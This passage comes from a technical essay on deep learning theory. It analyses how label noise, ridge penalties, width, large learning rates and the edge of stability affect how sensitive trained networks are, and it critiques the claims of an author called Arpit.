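| B_ii = s_i²/n | 0.5 | 0.5 | σ² |
| B_11 = 1, B_22 = 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11σ² |

The middle row shows the values for the training inputs. Averaged over the training set, the squared gradient component along v_i is ‖Jv_i‖²/n, which equals s_i²/n. If these averages were the same for new inputs, TPV would be σ²r/n, which is at most σ², however ill-conditioned J is. TPV exceeds σ² only when the average is larger for new inputs than for training inputs along some modes, usually weak ones.

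The singular values and the alignments are informative only together. For example, multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies each s_i² and each B_ii by 100 but leaves TPV unchanged. The smallest singular value is therefore reassuring only if it is large relative to the gradients at new inputs.

Near-duplicates in the training data are one source of weak modes. Suppose two training inputs have gradients that differ by a short vector h. Raising one output while lowering the other by the same amount requires moving the parameters along h, and the smallest singular value is at most ‖h‖/√2 if J has rank n. Noise gives the two inputs different targets, so fitting both takes a large step. How much this step harms predictions on other inputs depends on the size of their gradients' components along h.

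### Linear regression and the double-descent peak

Linear regression with d features has one weight per feature, so p = d and J is the data matrix. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, new inputs vary equally in every direction, so B_ii = 1 for every mode and TPV is σ² Σ_i 1/s_i². For Gaussian features, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) calculated the expected TPV exactly in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. It is σ²n/(d − n − 1) when d is at least n + 2, σ²d/(n − d − 1) when d is at most n − 2, and infinite in between. When n is much smaller than d, it is about σ²n/d, the approximation Arpit gives.

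The two kinds of TPV are given below for n = 100 training examples. The singular values range approximately from |√d − √n| to √d + √n, by the usual random-matrix estimate.

| Features d | Singular values, roughly | TPV | Training-set TPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 to 13 | 0.11σ² | 0.10σ² |
| 90 | 0.5 to 19 | 10σ² | 0.90σ² |
| 100 | near 0 to 20 | infinite | σ² |
| 110 | 0.5 to 20 | 11σ² | σ² |
| 201 | 4 to 24 | σ² | σ² |
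| 1,000 | 22 to 42 | 0.11σ² | σ² |
| 10,000 | 90 to 110 | 0.010σ² | σ² |

The TPV column rises to a peak at d = n and then falls. This rise and fall is the core of double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training set, and falls again. At the peak, some singular values are close to zero, and new inputs have components along those modes as large as along any others. When d is much larger than n, the rows of the data matrix are nearly perpendicular, and every mode is strong. The expected TPV is infinite around d = n because extremely small singular values are common enough to make the average diverge, although any single dataset gives a finite value.

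Double-descent curves usually come from models trained from scratch, while TPV describes retraining from w*. In linear regression, TPV and the test error of a model trained from scratch have the same noise term, but the test error also has other terms. In Belkin and colleagues' model, the signal carried by omitted features acts like extra label noise, so a peak can appear even with clean labels. They also show that the second descent depends on the order in which features are added. If the most useful features come first, the lowest test error occurs at or below d = n.

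*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon back three decades before its modern rediscovery and shows that it also occurs outside neural networks, with matching curves for the image classifier ResNet-18 and a linear model. The peak can also occur away from d = n. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) fits regressions on a chosen number of principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, while adding further raw features. Varying the number of components and the number of raw features separately made it possible to move the peak, remove it or create several.

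They also replace the raw parameter count with an effective one, based on how strongly each prediction depends on the noisy training labels. In the notation used here, the effective number of parameters on new inputs is n·TPV/σ². This number is about 1 for the last row of the table, although the model has 10,000 weights and fits 100 noisy labels exactly. In their experiments with trees, boosting and regression, test error again follows a single U-shaped curve when plotted against the effective count. They did not test deep networks.

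Ridge penalties and early stopping flatten the peak because they limit the contribution of weak modes. With a ridge penalty λ, mode i contributes B_ii s_i²/(s_i² + λ)² instead of B_ii/s_i². This is at most B_ii/(4λ), however small s_i is. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof by Hastie and others that the best ridge penalty removes double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests early stopping as a possible reason.

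Label noise is one of several sources of randomness in a trained model. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) separates these sources in regression on random features and argues that the usual split into bias and variance is too coarse to explain the double descent curve. The variance from label noise doesn't always shrink as a network grows. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) derives it for a two-layer linear network with a random first layer and a ridge penalty on the second, where it rises steadily with width. With enough noise per training example, an intermediate width is best. Such a network can compute only linear functions of its d inputs, so extra hidden units don't add the new independent features that make TPV fall in the table.

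### When fitting noise is harmless

At d = 10,000 the linear model reproduces all the noise in its training labels, and its predictions elsewhere barely move. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for features of unequal variance. Let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions of the inputs. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

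r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)/μ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)²/Σ_{i>k} μ_i².

Both equal the number of remaining directions if their variances are equal, and both shrink if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the error from label noise is, up to constant factors,

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

If k* is larger than that, the error is at least a constant fraction of σ². Bartlett and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient. Overfitting is benign when there are a few important directions and a very large number of unimportant ones.

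For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.001. The small directions add about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 to every squared singular value, much as a ridge penalty of 100 would. The ten strong modes have s_i² of about 1,100 and B_ii of about 0.9, and together contribute 0.008σ². The other 990 modes have s_i² of about 100 but B_ii of only 0.001, and together contribute 0.010σ². TPV is therefore about 0.018σ², compared with σ² on the training set, because nearly all of the fitted noise lies along directions in which any one new input has only a small component.

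The number of small directions affects TPV more than their variance does. With 1,100 of them instead of 100,000, TPV would be about 9σ², because the model would be close to the double-descent peak. Halving their variance would hardly change TPV, because B_ii and s_i² would both halve in the weak modes.

For a fixed distribution of infinite-dimensional inputs, few decay rates satisfy the condition. Bartlett and colleagues show that if μ_k falls as a power of k times a power of log k, overfitting is benign only when μ_k falls as 1/k times a logarithmic factor that keeps the sum finite. Finite-dimensional inputs can satisfy the condition more easily. Even if the main variances decay exponentially, overfitting is benign when the dimension grows faster than n and a small variance is added in every direction, provided that these added variances sum to well below n but not exponentially less.

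*Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) later proved similar results under weaker assumptions about the data distribution. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends them to exact fits that minimize norms other than the Euclidean norm, which matters because other optimizers can select such fits.

The TPV formula extends the expression for variance in benign overfitting to nonlinear networks, with J in place of the data matrix. Arpit describes the formula as extending benign overfitting, but it does not extend Bartlett and colleagues' main result, which predicts from the input distribution alone when that variance is small. Their proof assumes features that are fixed before training and built from independent components. A trained network's gradients depend on its training examples, so for networks B_ii has to be measured or derived in some other way.

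### Can training inputs stand in for new ones?

Measuring TPV on the training set would be convenient, since it requires no held-out data. Arpit distinguishes four regimes:

| Regime | Training-set TPV | TPV on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty λ | (σ²/n) Σ_i (s_i²/(s_i² + λ))² | σ² Σ_i B_ii s_i²/(s_i² + λ)² |
| Full interpolation: r = n, no penalty | σ² | σ² Σ_i B_ii/s_i² |
| Rank-deficient: r < n, no penalty | σ²r/n | σ² Σ_i B_ii/s_i² |
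| Large noise | near σ² if the network fits the noise | the linear formula may fail |

In the running example with λ = 0.01, TPV on the training set is 0.62σ². TPV on new inputs is also 0.62σ² if B_ii = s_i²/n, but it is 25σ² if B_ii = 1.

Under full interpolation, every training output moves to its noisy target, so training-set TPV is σ² for any architecture and can't be used to compare models. Arpit argues that TPV on new inputs is also σ² in this case, if the training and new inputs come from the same distribution and the averages over gradients have converged enough that B_ii ≈ s_i²/n.

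Arpit's own linear case contradicts this. There the training value is σ² and the value on new inputs is about σ²n/d, a hundred times smaller when n = 100 and d = 10,000. The values differ, even though both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, because the training data determine the directions v_i. A training gradient lies entirely in the span of these directions, and its squared length averages d. A new gradient has the same average squared length, but only n/d of it falls in that span. So B_ii is 1 while s_i²/n is about d/n. The values on training and new inputs agree by coincidence at d = 2n + 1, and approximately when d is much smaller than n, where the model can't interpolate. *A U-turn on Double Descent* reports the same difference, with the effective number of parameters constant on training inputs and falling on new ones.

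Arpit observed such a gap in small networks trained with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Training-set TPV levelled off near σ², while TPV on new inputs kept falling with width and followed the formula. Arpit suggests that the gap arises because large noise causes large weight changes, which weaken the theorem described below. But in the linearized model both kinds of TPV are proportional to σ², so their ratio doesn't depend on the amount of noise, and interpolation is enough to produce the gap. This doesn't explain why a run with ten times less noise showed better agreement. That explanation must involve either nonlinearity or a detail of the training procedure, such as how completely the network fitted the noise.

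The theorem covers a different kind of disturbance. For random weight changes with mean zero and covariance matrix C, the first-order TPV is Tr(HC), where H is the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over the inputs in question. Arpit assumes that every weight receives independent noise of the same variance τ², so that C = τ²I. TPV is then τ² times the average squared length of the gradient. The proof compares this average on training and new inputs in three steps:

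- At random initialization the weights don't depend on the data, so by the law of large numbers the two averages agree for large samples.
- On the training inputs, the tangent kernel of a very wide network hardly changes during training, so neither does the average.
- The same is true of the kernel on the new inputs.

Training-set TPV therefore approaches TPV on new inputs as the width and both samples grow, whether or not the network predicts well. The bound on the difference may be very loose, because it is proportional to Tr(C) = pτ², which increases with the size of the network. The argument also relies on lazy training, since a network whose kernel changes substantially could have larger gradients on its training inputs than on other inputs.

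Label noise violates the assumption of equal noise in all weight directions, because the weight changes it causes have covariance σ² Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ/s_i², which is largest along the weak modes and zero in the null space. A network with a million weights and 1,000 training outputs would receive noise in at most 0.1% of its weight directions. The resulting changes in predictions depend mostly on the gradients along the weak modes, which training constrained least, whereas under equal noise they depend on the gradients' total length, which strong modes and the null space can dominate. The theorem suits rounding error much better, and the close agreement that Arpit measured in many label-noise experiments, described in a later section, needs a different explanation.

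### What extra width guarantees

Arpit argues that wide networks are robust to label noise because width keeps the singular values of J away from zero. Arpit cites Du and colleagues (2018) for two-layer ReLU networks, and Bombari and colleagues (2022) for deep networks whose number of weights is at least proportional to n. The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJᵀ is s_n², and the theory of this eigenvalue is now fairly complete, though most of it concerns random initialization.

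In *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020) study deep ReLU networks with random weights and random, well-spread inputs. The tangent kernel is a sum of one matrix per layer, none of which has negative eigenvalues, so a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of any one of these matrices also holds for the whole kernel. They prove that such a bound exists if one hidden layer has roughly n units, up to logarithmic factors, wherever that layer is and even if the others are much narrower. With standard weight initializations, an upper bound matches this lower bound up to a constant factor. A cruder argument that compares the network with its infinite-width limit entry by entry would require about n⁴ units in every layer.

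Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, sharpen an earlier bound for smooth activation functions. Their lower bound is proportional to the width m, the squared scaling factor on the network's output, and a measure of how distinguishable the training inputs are. Once m is somewhat larger than n, the probability that the bound fails is exponentially small in m. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound that holds for a fixed dataset instead of a random one, but only for the infinite-width kernel.

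How much do these results say about TPV? The alignments add up to at most the mean squared length of the gradient at new inputs, so

TPV ≤ σ² · (mean of ‖g(x)‖²)/s_n²

when J has rank n. Only the ratio matters. If the output scaling factor is 1, Tsipory and colleagues' bound on s_n² grows in proportion to width. If the factor is 1/√m, as in much of the theory of wide networks, the bound doesn't grow at all. This difference has no effect on TPV because the scaling factor multiplies the gradients at new inputs too.

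In Nguyen and colleagues' infinite-width limit, the smallest eigenvalue and the squared length of a typical gradient grow at the same rate as the squared length of the inputs, so TPV is at most a constant times σ². This rules out a blow-up like the double-descent peak, but it doesn't show that TPV becomes small. In the linearized model, TPV depends only on the tangent kernel's values among training inputs and between training and new inputs. As the kernel approaches its infinite-width limit, TPV at initialization approaches a fixed value, so widening the network further changes TPV little. Linear regression behaves differently because each new feature adds independent information about the inputs, whereas widening a network doesn't change its inputs.

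A kernel can have a positive smallest eigenvalue and still be badly conditioned. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the sum of the infinite-width kernel's eigenvalues and the square root of the sum of their squares both grow in proportion to n, the number of training outputs. The largest eigenvalue therefore also grows in proportion to n, while the smallest is at most the average, which stays constant. This means the condition number of J grows at least as fast as √n, so with 10,000 training outputs it would be on the order of 100 or more. Extra width doesn't remove this spread, because a wide network's kernel is close to the infinite-width one.

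The reference model is a trained network, so a bound proved at initialization must still hold after training. A change in J can lower its smallest singular value by at most the largest singular value of that change. If the weights move so little that J changes by less than s_n, a weaker bound still holds. Arpit relies on this argument, citing a proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2019) that stochastic gradient descent stays near initialization in sufficiently wide networks. The argument does not cover networks with substantial feature learning. It also does not cover classification with the cross-entropy loss unless something like weight decay limits the weights. Without such a limit, the weights keep growing and the kernel drifts, as Tsipory and colleagues note.

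Tsipory and colleagues go beyond lazy training by adding random noise to every step, together with a matching weight decay. This keeps the distribution of the weights close enough to the initial one that events that are very rare at initialization stay rare throughout training. A nearly singular kernel is extremely unlikely at initialization, so it remains unlikely even though individual weights may move a long way. In their experiments with one hidden layer, J turned substantially away from its initial direction, while the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix, built from the hidden units' outputs, stayed well above zero.

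To guarantee a low training loss on n examples, the theorem requires on the order of n² units with one hidden layer and n³ units per layer in deeper networks, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 examples, that is about a million or a billion units per layer. The constant noise keeps the training loss above zero, so the main theorem doesn't describe a reference model that fits its training data exactly. For one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues prove that turning the noise off after a while can bring the loss to zero, with a probability that approaches one in some settings.

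Practical networks are far narrower than this, and their Jacobians can be very badly conditioned. When Arpit tried to evaluate the TPV formula on MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel appeared to span six to eight orders of magnitude, even with a small ridge term added. This corresponds to a condition number for J of at least 1,000 to 10,000, and the standard iterative solver did not converge. Low TPV in such a network would have to come from alignment, meaning that predictions on new inputs depend little on the weakest modes.

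## Theory: how renewed noise and large steps choose among solutions

Label noise added once does most of its damage through the weakest modes, while a large learning rate and noise renewed at every step act mainly through the strongest. A large learning rate and renewed noise can each favour some solutions over others, even though all of them have zero training loss.

### Which fits gradient descent can settle on

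Gradient descent can settle at an exact fit only if s_1², the largest squared singular value of the Jacobian there, is below 2/η. In the running example, this means η must be below about 0.22. Above that limit, each step multiplies the error along the strong mode by 1 − ηs_1², which is below −1, so the weights jump back and forth across the fit and land farther away each time. At η = 0.23, an error of 0.001 grows past 0.8 within 100 steps.

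In the linearized model every fit has the same Jacobian, so this condition only determines which learning rates work. In a real network J varies along the set of exact fits, and the condition rules some of them out. The smallest example has two weights u and v, the output uv and the target 1. The exact fits form the curve uv = 1. J is the single row (v, u), with squared singular value s² = u² + v². Its minimum along the curve is 2, at the balanced fits u = v = 1 and u = v = −1. With η = 0.4, gradient descent can settle only where s² is below 5, so |u| must lie between about 0.46 and 2.19. With η above 1 it can't settle at any fit.

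Liang and Montúfar, in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derive the exact largest learning rate that still converges in problems of this kind. Suppose training starts right beside an exact fit with squared singular value s², and η is below 1. For almost every such starting point, their formula and the stability condition together give three cases:

- If η is below 2/s², the weights return to a nearby fit.
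- If η is between 2/s² and 4/s², they leave and converge to a different fit, whose squared singular value is at most 2/η.
- If η is above 4/s², they never converge to a fit.

The second case matters for retraining because, if training resumes with a much larger learning rate, a tiny disturbance can make the weights leave the neighbourhood of w* permanently. The Jacobian at w* then no longer predicts where they end up.

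### The edge of stability

The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which equals s_1² at an exact fit. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues observed that when full-batch gradient descent trains a neural network, the sharpness tends to rise early in training until it reaches the stability limit, 2/η, and then stay near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They named this regime the edge of stability. The comparison with 2/η also holds when the loss is an average over n examples, because the matching learning rate is then n times larger.

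Sharpness can rise without large steps. Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, trained networks with a solver accurate enough to stay away from the edge, and the sharpness still rose. They traced the increase to the derivatives of successive layers, which line up during training so that a small change near the input produces a large change in the output.

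Why don't the weights diverge once they reach the limit? Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, summarize an explanation by Damian and colleagues (2023). Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and z the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Approximately,

x_{t+1} = −(1 + ηz_t)x_t and z_{t+1} = z_t + η(ρ − κx_t²/2),

where ρ is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness and κ measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. While z is positive, the oscillation grows. Once x² exceeds 2ρ/κ, the sharpness starts to fall, and when it drops below 2/η the oscillation dies down again. The restoring term comes from the third derivative of the loss, so the linearized model can't produce it. Averaged over the oscillations, the weights follow gradient descent with an added constraint that the sharpness stay at or below 2/η. *A Bifurcation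 Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) proves, under mild conditions, that gradient descent at the threshold converges to the set of minimizers and drifts along it toward lower sharpness.

Noise from random batches pushes the sharpness below 2/η. The noise adds to x² at every step, so the oscillation can stay the same size only if the factor 1 + ηz is below one. Liao and colleagues calculate that the sharpness settles ηκN/(4ρ) below 2/η, where N is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Smaller batches are noisier, so they lead to flatter solutions. The predicted gaps agreed with measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

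In October 2026, Cai, Huang and colleagues extended the evidence to language models in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, which studied pretraining runs with up to 787 million weights. They replaced the loss around a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation. They counted the checkpoint as at the edge if a slightly larger learning rate made training on the approximation diverge but hardly changed real training. In one run, the approximation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Most checkpoints were at the edge. This stopped being true when the learning rate became small enough, for example after decay, or when the batch size fell below a threshold.

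Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature in all their runs, and had to compensate for it before they could apply this test. Neither JᵀJ nor its counterpart for the cross-entropy loss has negative eigenvalues, so the negative curvature must come from the other part of the Hessian, which is zero at an exact fit. J therefore gives only part of the curvature in language-model pretraining.

### How far minibatch noise spreads the weights

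Even well below the edge, stochastic gradient descent keeps jittering as long as individual examples have errors. A batch of b examples, drawn at random with replacement, gives the gradient estimate (n/b) Σ_j e_j g_j, where e_j is the error on example j and g_j the gradient of its output. On average this equals the full gradient. Arpit makes two approximations to describe its scatter. The first drops a term that depends on the full gradient, which is zero at a minimum anyway. The second assumes that the squared errors have the same mean σ² on every example and are unrelated to the sizes of the gradients. (In this formula σ² is the variance of the leftover errors, not of added label noise.)

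Arpit applies the second approximation only to the total noise. Applied mode by mode, it gives the noise in the gradient along v_i a variance of nσ²s_i²/b. In the steady state, the shrinkage at each step balances the new noise, so the variance V_i of the displacement satisfies

V_i = (1 − ηs_i²)²V_i + η²nσ²s_i²/b, which gives V_i = ηnσ²/(b(2 − ηs_i²)).

If ηs_i² is small, V_i is close to ηnσ²/(2b) for every mode. Strong modes receive more noise, but gradient descent also pulls the weights back harder along them, and the two effects cancel. Null directions receive no noise in the linearized model.

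A displacement a_i changes the training outputs by s_i a_i, so training-set TPV is the sum of s_i²V_i divided by n:

TPV ≈ (ησ²/2b) Σ_i s_i² ≈ (ησ²/2b) Tr(H).

This is Arpit's result. The last step replaces JᵀJ with the Hessian H, which requires small errors. Arpit also uses the training inputs in place of new ones, and assumes a small learning rate and a run long enough to reach the steady state. The small-step assumption fails near the edge of stability. At ηs_i² = 1.8, the formula gives only a tenth of mode i's true contribution in the linearized model. A short run causes less error, because the modes that take longest to reach their steady state contribute least to the trace.

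In the linearized model, a minimum can have nonzero errors only if J has rank below n. If J has rank n, training removes all the errors, the noise fades with them, and the weights stop moving.

### Rounding error and the scale of the weights

Rounding to a grid of spacing q puts the same error variance, q²/12, in every weight, so TPV on the training inputs is

TPV ≈ (q²/12)(1/n) Σ_i s_i².

Arpit averages the loss over examples, so the TPV is q²/12 times the trace of the Hessian, without the 1/n. In the running example, a grid spacing of 0.1 gives a TPV of about 0.004, or a typical output error of 0.06, nearly all of it from the strong mode. On new inputs, the null-space part of the gradient also contributes.

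Dinh and colleagues raised the standard objection to such measures in 2017, that rescaling a network's weights can change the Hessian without changing the function. In the two-weight example, (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both give the output 1, but s² is about 100 at the first and 2 at the second. Arpit replies that the noise acts on the actual weights, so the difference is real. Rounding both weights to the same grid does 50 times as much damage at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). But if the grid spacing is proportional to the size of each weight, the expected damage is the same at both points.

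### Fresh target noise moves the weights along the set of fits

Suppose the reference model fits exactly and every training target receives a new random error of variance σ² at each step. With full batches the gradient noise has covariance σ²JᵀJ, this time without any assumption about leftover errors. The weights jitter around the fit with variance of about ησ²/2 along each mode. Measured against the clean targets, this raises the average loss by

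½ Σ_i s_i² · ησ²/2 = (ησ²/4)‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared singular values, or equivalently of the squared entries of J. All exact fits have the same clean loss, so even a small extra cost can decide among them. It acts like a penalty on ‖J‖², and the weights drift slowly toward fits where ‖J‖² is smaller.

In the two-weight example the drift follows from one line of algebra. If the error on the noisy target is e, a step changes (u, v) to (u − ηev, v − ηeu), and therefore

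u² − v² becomes (1 − η²e²)(u² − v²).

Positive and negative errors of the same size shrink the imbalance u² − v² equally, so their effects add up. On the curve uv = 1, a smaller imbalance means a smaller s². After a one-off change in the target, the error e soon approaches zero and the imbalance stops changing. Fresh noise keeps e from settling at zero, so the imbalance keeps shrinking, by a fraction of about η²σ² per step. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, it halves in about 7,000 steps. Starting from (2, 0.5), s² falls from 4.25 toward 2.

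The linearized model has no such drift because its gradients never have a component in the null space. In the real network, J changes slightly as the weights jitter, so successive gradients span slightly different directions, and their small components along the set of fits add up.

Blanc, Damian, Li and their coauthors developed this theory between 2020 and 2022. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Learning the identity*. They trained a network of two linear layers to copy its input, with fresh inputs and target noise at every step. The two layers solve the task whenever one undoes the other, so there are infinitely many solutions. In the simplest solution, each layer leaves its input unchanged.

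Their theory adds to the loss a term proportional to the average squared length of the noisy gradient. When the noise is equally strong in every output, this term is smallest if each layer only rotates or reflects its input. The minimum is different when the noise is unequal. If the first layer stretches coordinate i by a factor a, the second must shrink it by the same factor, and the added term is proportional to a² + λ_i/a², where λ_i is the noise variance in that coordinate. This is smallest at a = λ_i^(1/4), so a coordinate with 16 times the noise variance should have twice the singular value. These are singular values of the first layer's weight matrix, not of J.

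In networks with 16 coordinates, the singular values, averaged over five runs, lay close to this fourth-root curve. Weight decay pulled them toward one, also as predicted. In a three-layer network, the first layer followed the fourth-root pattern, the last followed its inverse, and the middle layer had equal singular values. When Arditi and colleagues wrote the trainable part of each layer as a product of two matrices, that part shrank to zero without weight decay. Writing it this way changed the network's derivatives with respect to the weights but not the functions it could represent.

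Arditi and colleagues derive which solutions minimize the modified loss but don't prove that training reaches them, and their predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the noise varied along different axes. They also cite a result by Xu and colleagues (2026) that noise of unequal strength can select a sharper solution instead of the flattest fit. The drift is also slow, and the equal-noise experiments ran for two million steps, far longer than most fine-tuning.

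### Near the critical learning rate

At moderate learning rates, step size often has a mild effect on which solution training reaches. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves this for linear models in which each coefficient is a product of weights. Gradient descent reaches the solution that infinitesimally small steps would reach from a slightly different starting point, and the difference between the two starting points vanishes as the steps shrink.

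At the largest learning rates that still converge, this regularity can break down. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²e², so the imbalance grows instead of shrinking when |e| exceeds √2/η. On the boundary between starting points that converge and those that don't, the scaled error x = ηe follows the rule x → x³ − 3x. This well-known chaotic map folds the interval from −2 to 2 over itself three times. A trajectory that starts close to the boundary follows the same rule for a while, and its imbalance grows and shrinks in a pattern that depends on the exact starting point.

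For gradient descent that factors a number into the inner product of two vectors, Liang and Montúfar prove that every neighbourhood of a boundary point contains starting points that lead to fits with arbitrarily large weights. Such extreme endpoints have probability zero, but a random start in that neighbourhood has a positive chance of ending in any given range of sharpness between the minimum and 2/η. Near the boundary, gradient descent therefore has no simple preference for flat, balanced or nearby solutions.

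Even with a small weight decay penalty, gradient descent in the same problem ends at either the nearest or the farthest of the best solutions, and near the boundary a tiny change in the starting point can switch it from one to the other. With a sufficiently small learning rate, it always reaches the nearest, which is roughly consistent with the minimum-norm rule.

The proofs extend to matrix factorization only from special starting points. Liang and Montúfar also trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with many learning rates. Over a range of fairly large rates, the final sharpness stayed close to 2/η, as in the edge-of-stability studies. At still larger rates, it scattered over almost all values below 2/η, so the unpredictable regime exists in at least one ordinary network.

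*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) proves that large steps steadily remove the imbalance between layers. This is compatible with the result above because the theorem applies to small starting weights and to learning rates between 1 and √2 times the stability limit of the flattest fit. In the two-weight example, that means η between 1 and about 1.41, where no fit is stable and the weights oscillate around the balanced one without settling. Just below the limit, the oscillation can die out before the imbalance is gone. The identity above explains both outcomes, since the imbalance shrinks only while there are errors.

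### One-off noise and renewed noise

In the running example, the effects of one-off and renewed target noise depend differently on the spectrum. The figures for one-off noise are for training to convergence, and those for renewed noise are for full-batch training with η = 0.1.

| | Strong mode, s_1 = 3 | Weak mode, s_2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight displacement, one-off noise | 0.11σ² | 100σ² |
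| Squared weight displacement, renewed noise | 0.09σ² | 0.05σ² |
| Squared change in training outputs, one-off noise | σ² | σ² |
| Squared change in training outputs, renewed noise | 0.82σ² | 0.0005σ² |

The weak mode takes thousands of steps to respond to a change in the targets, so noise that is renewed at every step mostly averages out. Noise that is drawn once and kept fixed eventually moves the weights the full distance. Small singular values therefore amplify fixed noise, through the factor 1/s_i² in the label-noise formula, while large ones amplify the effect of renewed noise on the outputs.

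So a flat solution need not be robust to label noise. The trace of JᵀJ is 9.01 in this example, and the weak mode contributes only 0.01 of it. Making that mode ten times weaker would lower the trace slightly. It would also multiply the mode's contribution to TPV under one-off noise by 100, if the gradients on new inputs kept the same component along the mode.

Arpit compared TPV with sharpness in four-layer ReLU networks trained at seven weight-decay settings from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The 3,000 training examples had targets from a linear rule. Arpit estimated each trained network's sharpness as ‖J‖²/n, the average squared gradient length. Arpit then added noise to the network's own outputs, retrained it on these noisy targets and measured how far its predictions moved, repeating this 50 times per network. Ranking the networks by training-set TPV gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them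 by TPV on new inputs. Ranking them by sharpness gave nearly the opposite order, and the flattest network was the most sensitive to label noise.

Arpit attributes the reversal to weight decay acting on the weak end of the spectrum, which sharpness doesn't measure. This is consistent with the theory, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Retraining lasted only 20 full-batch steps, probably too few for very weak modes to absorb their noise. The seven networks may also have been very similar. With AdamW at the stated learning rate, 100 training steps at the strongest weight decay shrink the weights by only about 3%, and the weakest has almost no effect. The test does show that sharpness can be a misleading guide to label-noise sensitivity. It is still unknown how often this happens across networks that differ more.

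## Theory: why the linear approximation improves with width

The edge of stability and the slow drift along the set of fits both come from terms that the linearized model drops. For a single output f and a small weight change δ, the first dropped term of the Taylor expansion is

½δᵀ(∇²f)δ,

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. Let ‖∇²f‖ be the largest absolute eigenvalue this matrix has anywhere on the line from w* to w* + δ. The linear prediction is then off by at most ½‖∇²f‖‖δ‖², and the output's row of J changes by at most ‖∇²f‖‖δ‖.

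Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, proved that the second derivatives of a network's output f with respect to its weights shrink as the network's width m grows. Their networks have smooth activation functions and a linear output layer, and each layer divides its weighted sum by √m. If the network is wide enough, ‖∇²f‖ is very likely to be at most of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, within any fixed distance of the random initial weights. The length of the gradient of f stays about the same, so making the network 100 times wider makes the second derivatives about ten times smaller relative to the gradient. The result also covers residual networks and convolutional networks (where m is the number of channels).

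### The largest unit and all the units together

The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer and a single number x as input:

f = (1/√m) Σ_i v_i σ(w_i x),

where σ is the activation function, each output weight v_i is fixed at 1 or −1, and only the w_i train. Each w_i affects only its own unit, so ∇²f is diagonal, with entries v_i σ''(w_i x)x²/√m. The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, and adding more units doesn't make that entry larger. The gradient also has entries of order 1/√m, but its length combines all m of them and stays of order 1. With 10,000 units, ‖∇²f‖ is about 0.01 and the gradient's length is about 1.

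If a weight change of length 1 is shared equally among m units, each weight moves by 1/√m. The linear effects are of size 1/m per unit and add up to 1, while the quadratic effects are of size 1/m^(3/2) per unit and add up to only 1/√m.

In a deeper network, ∇²f also has entries that link different layers. Liu and colleagues bound the size of ∇²f using the largest derivative of the output with respect to any single hidden unit, while the gradient's length depends on those derivatives combined. At random initialization, the largest derivative exceeds a typical one by only a logarithmic factor. But the constant in the bound grows quickly with depth. It is 1,110 for ten layers whose functions don't amplify changes, so if the other factors are near one, the bound is informative only above about a million units per layer.

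### Two ways to scale the output

Width has this effect only if the output is scaled suitably. Consider a network whose output is c Σ_i ½w_i², with every weight equal to 1. Its output must rise by ε. All the derivatives equal c, so the minimum-norm change of the linearized model moves every weight by ε/(cm). The real output then rises by ε plus a quadratic error of ε²/(2cm). For ε = 0.3:

| Output scaling c | Width | Move of each weight | Length of the whole change | Error |
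|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 100 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.0045 |
| 1/√m | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.00045 |
| 1/m | 100 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.045 |
| 1/m | 10,000 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.045 |

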